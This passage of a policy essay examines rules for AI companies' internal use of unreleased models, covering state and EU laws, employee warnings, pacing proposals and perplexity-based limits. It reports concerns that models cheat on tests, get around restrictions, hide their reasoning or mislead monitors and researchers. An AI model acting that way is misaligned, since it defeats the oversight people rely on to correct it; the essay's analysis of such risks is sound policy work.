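The third reason to keep some gap is to allow **cautious trials inside the company**. A developer's staff can find faults before they affect customers, as OpenAI's staff did with its model for very long tasks. The post acknowledges this but favours trying a model internally on lower-stakes work before using it for AI research. That seems sensible, given OpenAI's warning that a model used for research could mislead researchers and weaken the safety of later models.

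### Released models only

Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. He doesn't think this would slow AI development enough by itself, but he likes it because it is clear, would leave the companies' revenue largely intact and would still let the United States stay ahead of China. The AI Futures post similarly suggests that models that can almost automate AI research should be released publicly before they are used in research.

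Brinton's rule would make an unreleased model far less valuable to its developer. A company that delays a release now loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. Under the rule, it would lose that use too, which would give it a good reason to fix the model quickly, but also to declare it safe too soon. OpenAI was able to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it lost so little by doing so, and it would have lost more under the rule.

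The rule would also have to define what counts as a release, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. If releasing Fable 5 counts, Anthropic's staff could do research with a version that the public can't use. If it doesn't, hardly any frontier model would qualify. According to the AI Futures post, Anthropic has also begun trying to block the use of its public models for frontier AI research. The public might therefore get a model without the ability that the rule is about.

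A developer also cannot train or test a model without running it, so the rule would need exceptions for evaluation and safety work. It would also need inspectors who could tell from a company's records whether a model was being tested or was doing research. Debugging the code that trains a successor, for example, could reasonably count as either.

If companies did comply, the direct slowdown would probably be modest. Anthropic's researchers would have been using models about 5 points weaker on average, which is about two months of progress at the current pace. The rule might increase transparency more than it slows progress.

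### What the law requires before and after release

The AI Futures post raises the concern that safety laws widen the gap because they apply at release. Many of the duties in these laws do apply at release, but not all of them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model of that size, they must publish a report on its catastrophic risks that includes the results of their assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A developer's published safety framework must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.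 The post doesn't mention these internal duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and closely follows the Californian law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties mainly apply once the provider puts the model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then.

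| Law | Duties that begin at release | What covers a model in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a report on the model's risks and tests | The safety framework, regular risk summaries to the state and reports of certain serious incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Little before the model reaches the market, though the provider may have to notify the European Commission before then |

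The EU AI Act's introductory text says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes if these aren't essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers staff who use an unreleased Claude to write the code behind the public one. Once a model is on the market, its provider must also consider risks that arose during its development, but any harm from internal use may already have happened by then.

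None of these laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop using a model internally. The United States also has no federal licensing or compulsory testing before release, which Common Dreams criticizes in *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would adopt much of California and New York's approach, including reports on internal use, and add a power to order emergency shutdowns. It would also permanently override the state laws, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

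A regulator that gets only a developer's summaries could easily miss what they omit or understate. METR found that a public report from Anthropic had understated the acceleration. To catch such problems, a regulator would need the right to see the underlying scores, or an outside group with the kind of access METR had.

### Employees who doubt the next models

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control over it was growing dangerously fast. Some questioned whether the companies should ever release their newest models or only use them internally. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, while a more hopeful group thought the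 problems could be fixed.

The sources worried that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat on tests or get around restrictions, and that the most advanced ones increasingly hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Both concerns fit what OpenAI has reported about its own models. But the sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are at two large companies. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge how often the models behaved this way.

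According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It added that it might accept the cost of slowing down or holding back. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

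Anthropic's first point is nearly the same as the AI Futures Project's. If the company believes it, limiting a dangerous model to its own researchers isn't a solution, and the remaining options are to fix the model, stop using it, or not build it.

### Proposals to slow or stop successors

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of stronger models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. The case for the change is that pausing alone may give the lead to a less careful company. But a promise to stop only if others stop may never take effect, because every company can wait for the rest. It is also much harder to hold a company to a statement that it might slow down than to a promise that it will pause.

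On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged them to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He wants to start by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then have developers in democracies coordinate, and eventually reach agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's. He opposes a blanket moratorium, according to The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an article hostile to the plan. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, The Indian Express reports, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it.

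METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace by the time Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Most of the year METR measured came before his essay, so the finding isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored its own advice, though it does make Amodei's position look inconsistent. To return to its earlier pace, Anthropic would have to make about half as much progress each year as it does now.

A collective limit needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of N tokens,

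perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Companies could agree not to go below a certain value without certain safeguards. OpenAI published its own results, which show that its next internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

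Thezvi welcomes this but notes that the measure misses everything developers do after pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. Scores also depend on how each company tokenizes text and which test text it uses, so the companies would first have to agree on both.

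Competition with China limits how much American companies will slow down. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the required lead will keep changing, because people's sense of China's progress depends on much more than benchmarks. One way to enlarge the lead is to speed up American AI through self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow.

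The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and models with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If that is right, the bill would stop current products as well as their successors, and lawmakers who want only to freeze development would need to define the banned models more narrowly.

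In November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a smaller measure he would prioritize in the next Congress. METR's study suggests that such a ban will be difficult to write. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI to assist their research, so a ban that covered only AI building its successor without human help would leave nearly all of that acceleration legal. A ban on any help from AI would stop much of it, but would also apply to an engineer who asks Claude to find a bug.
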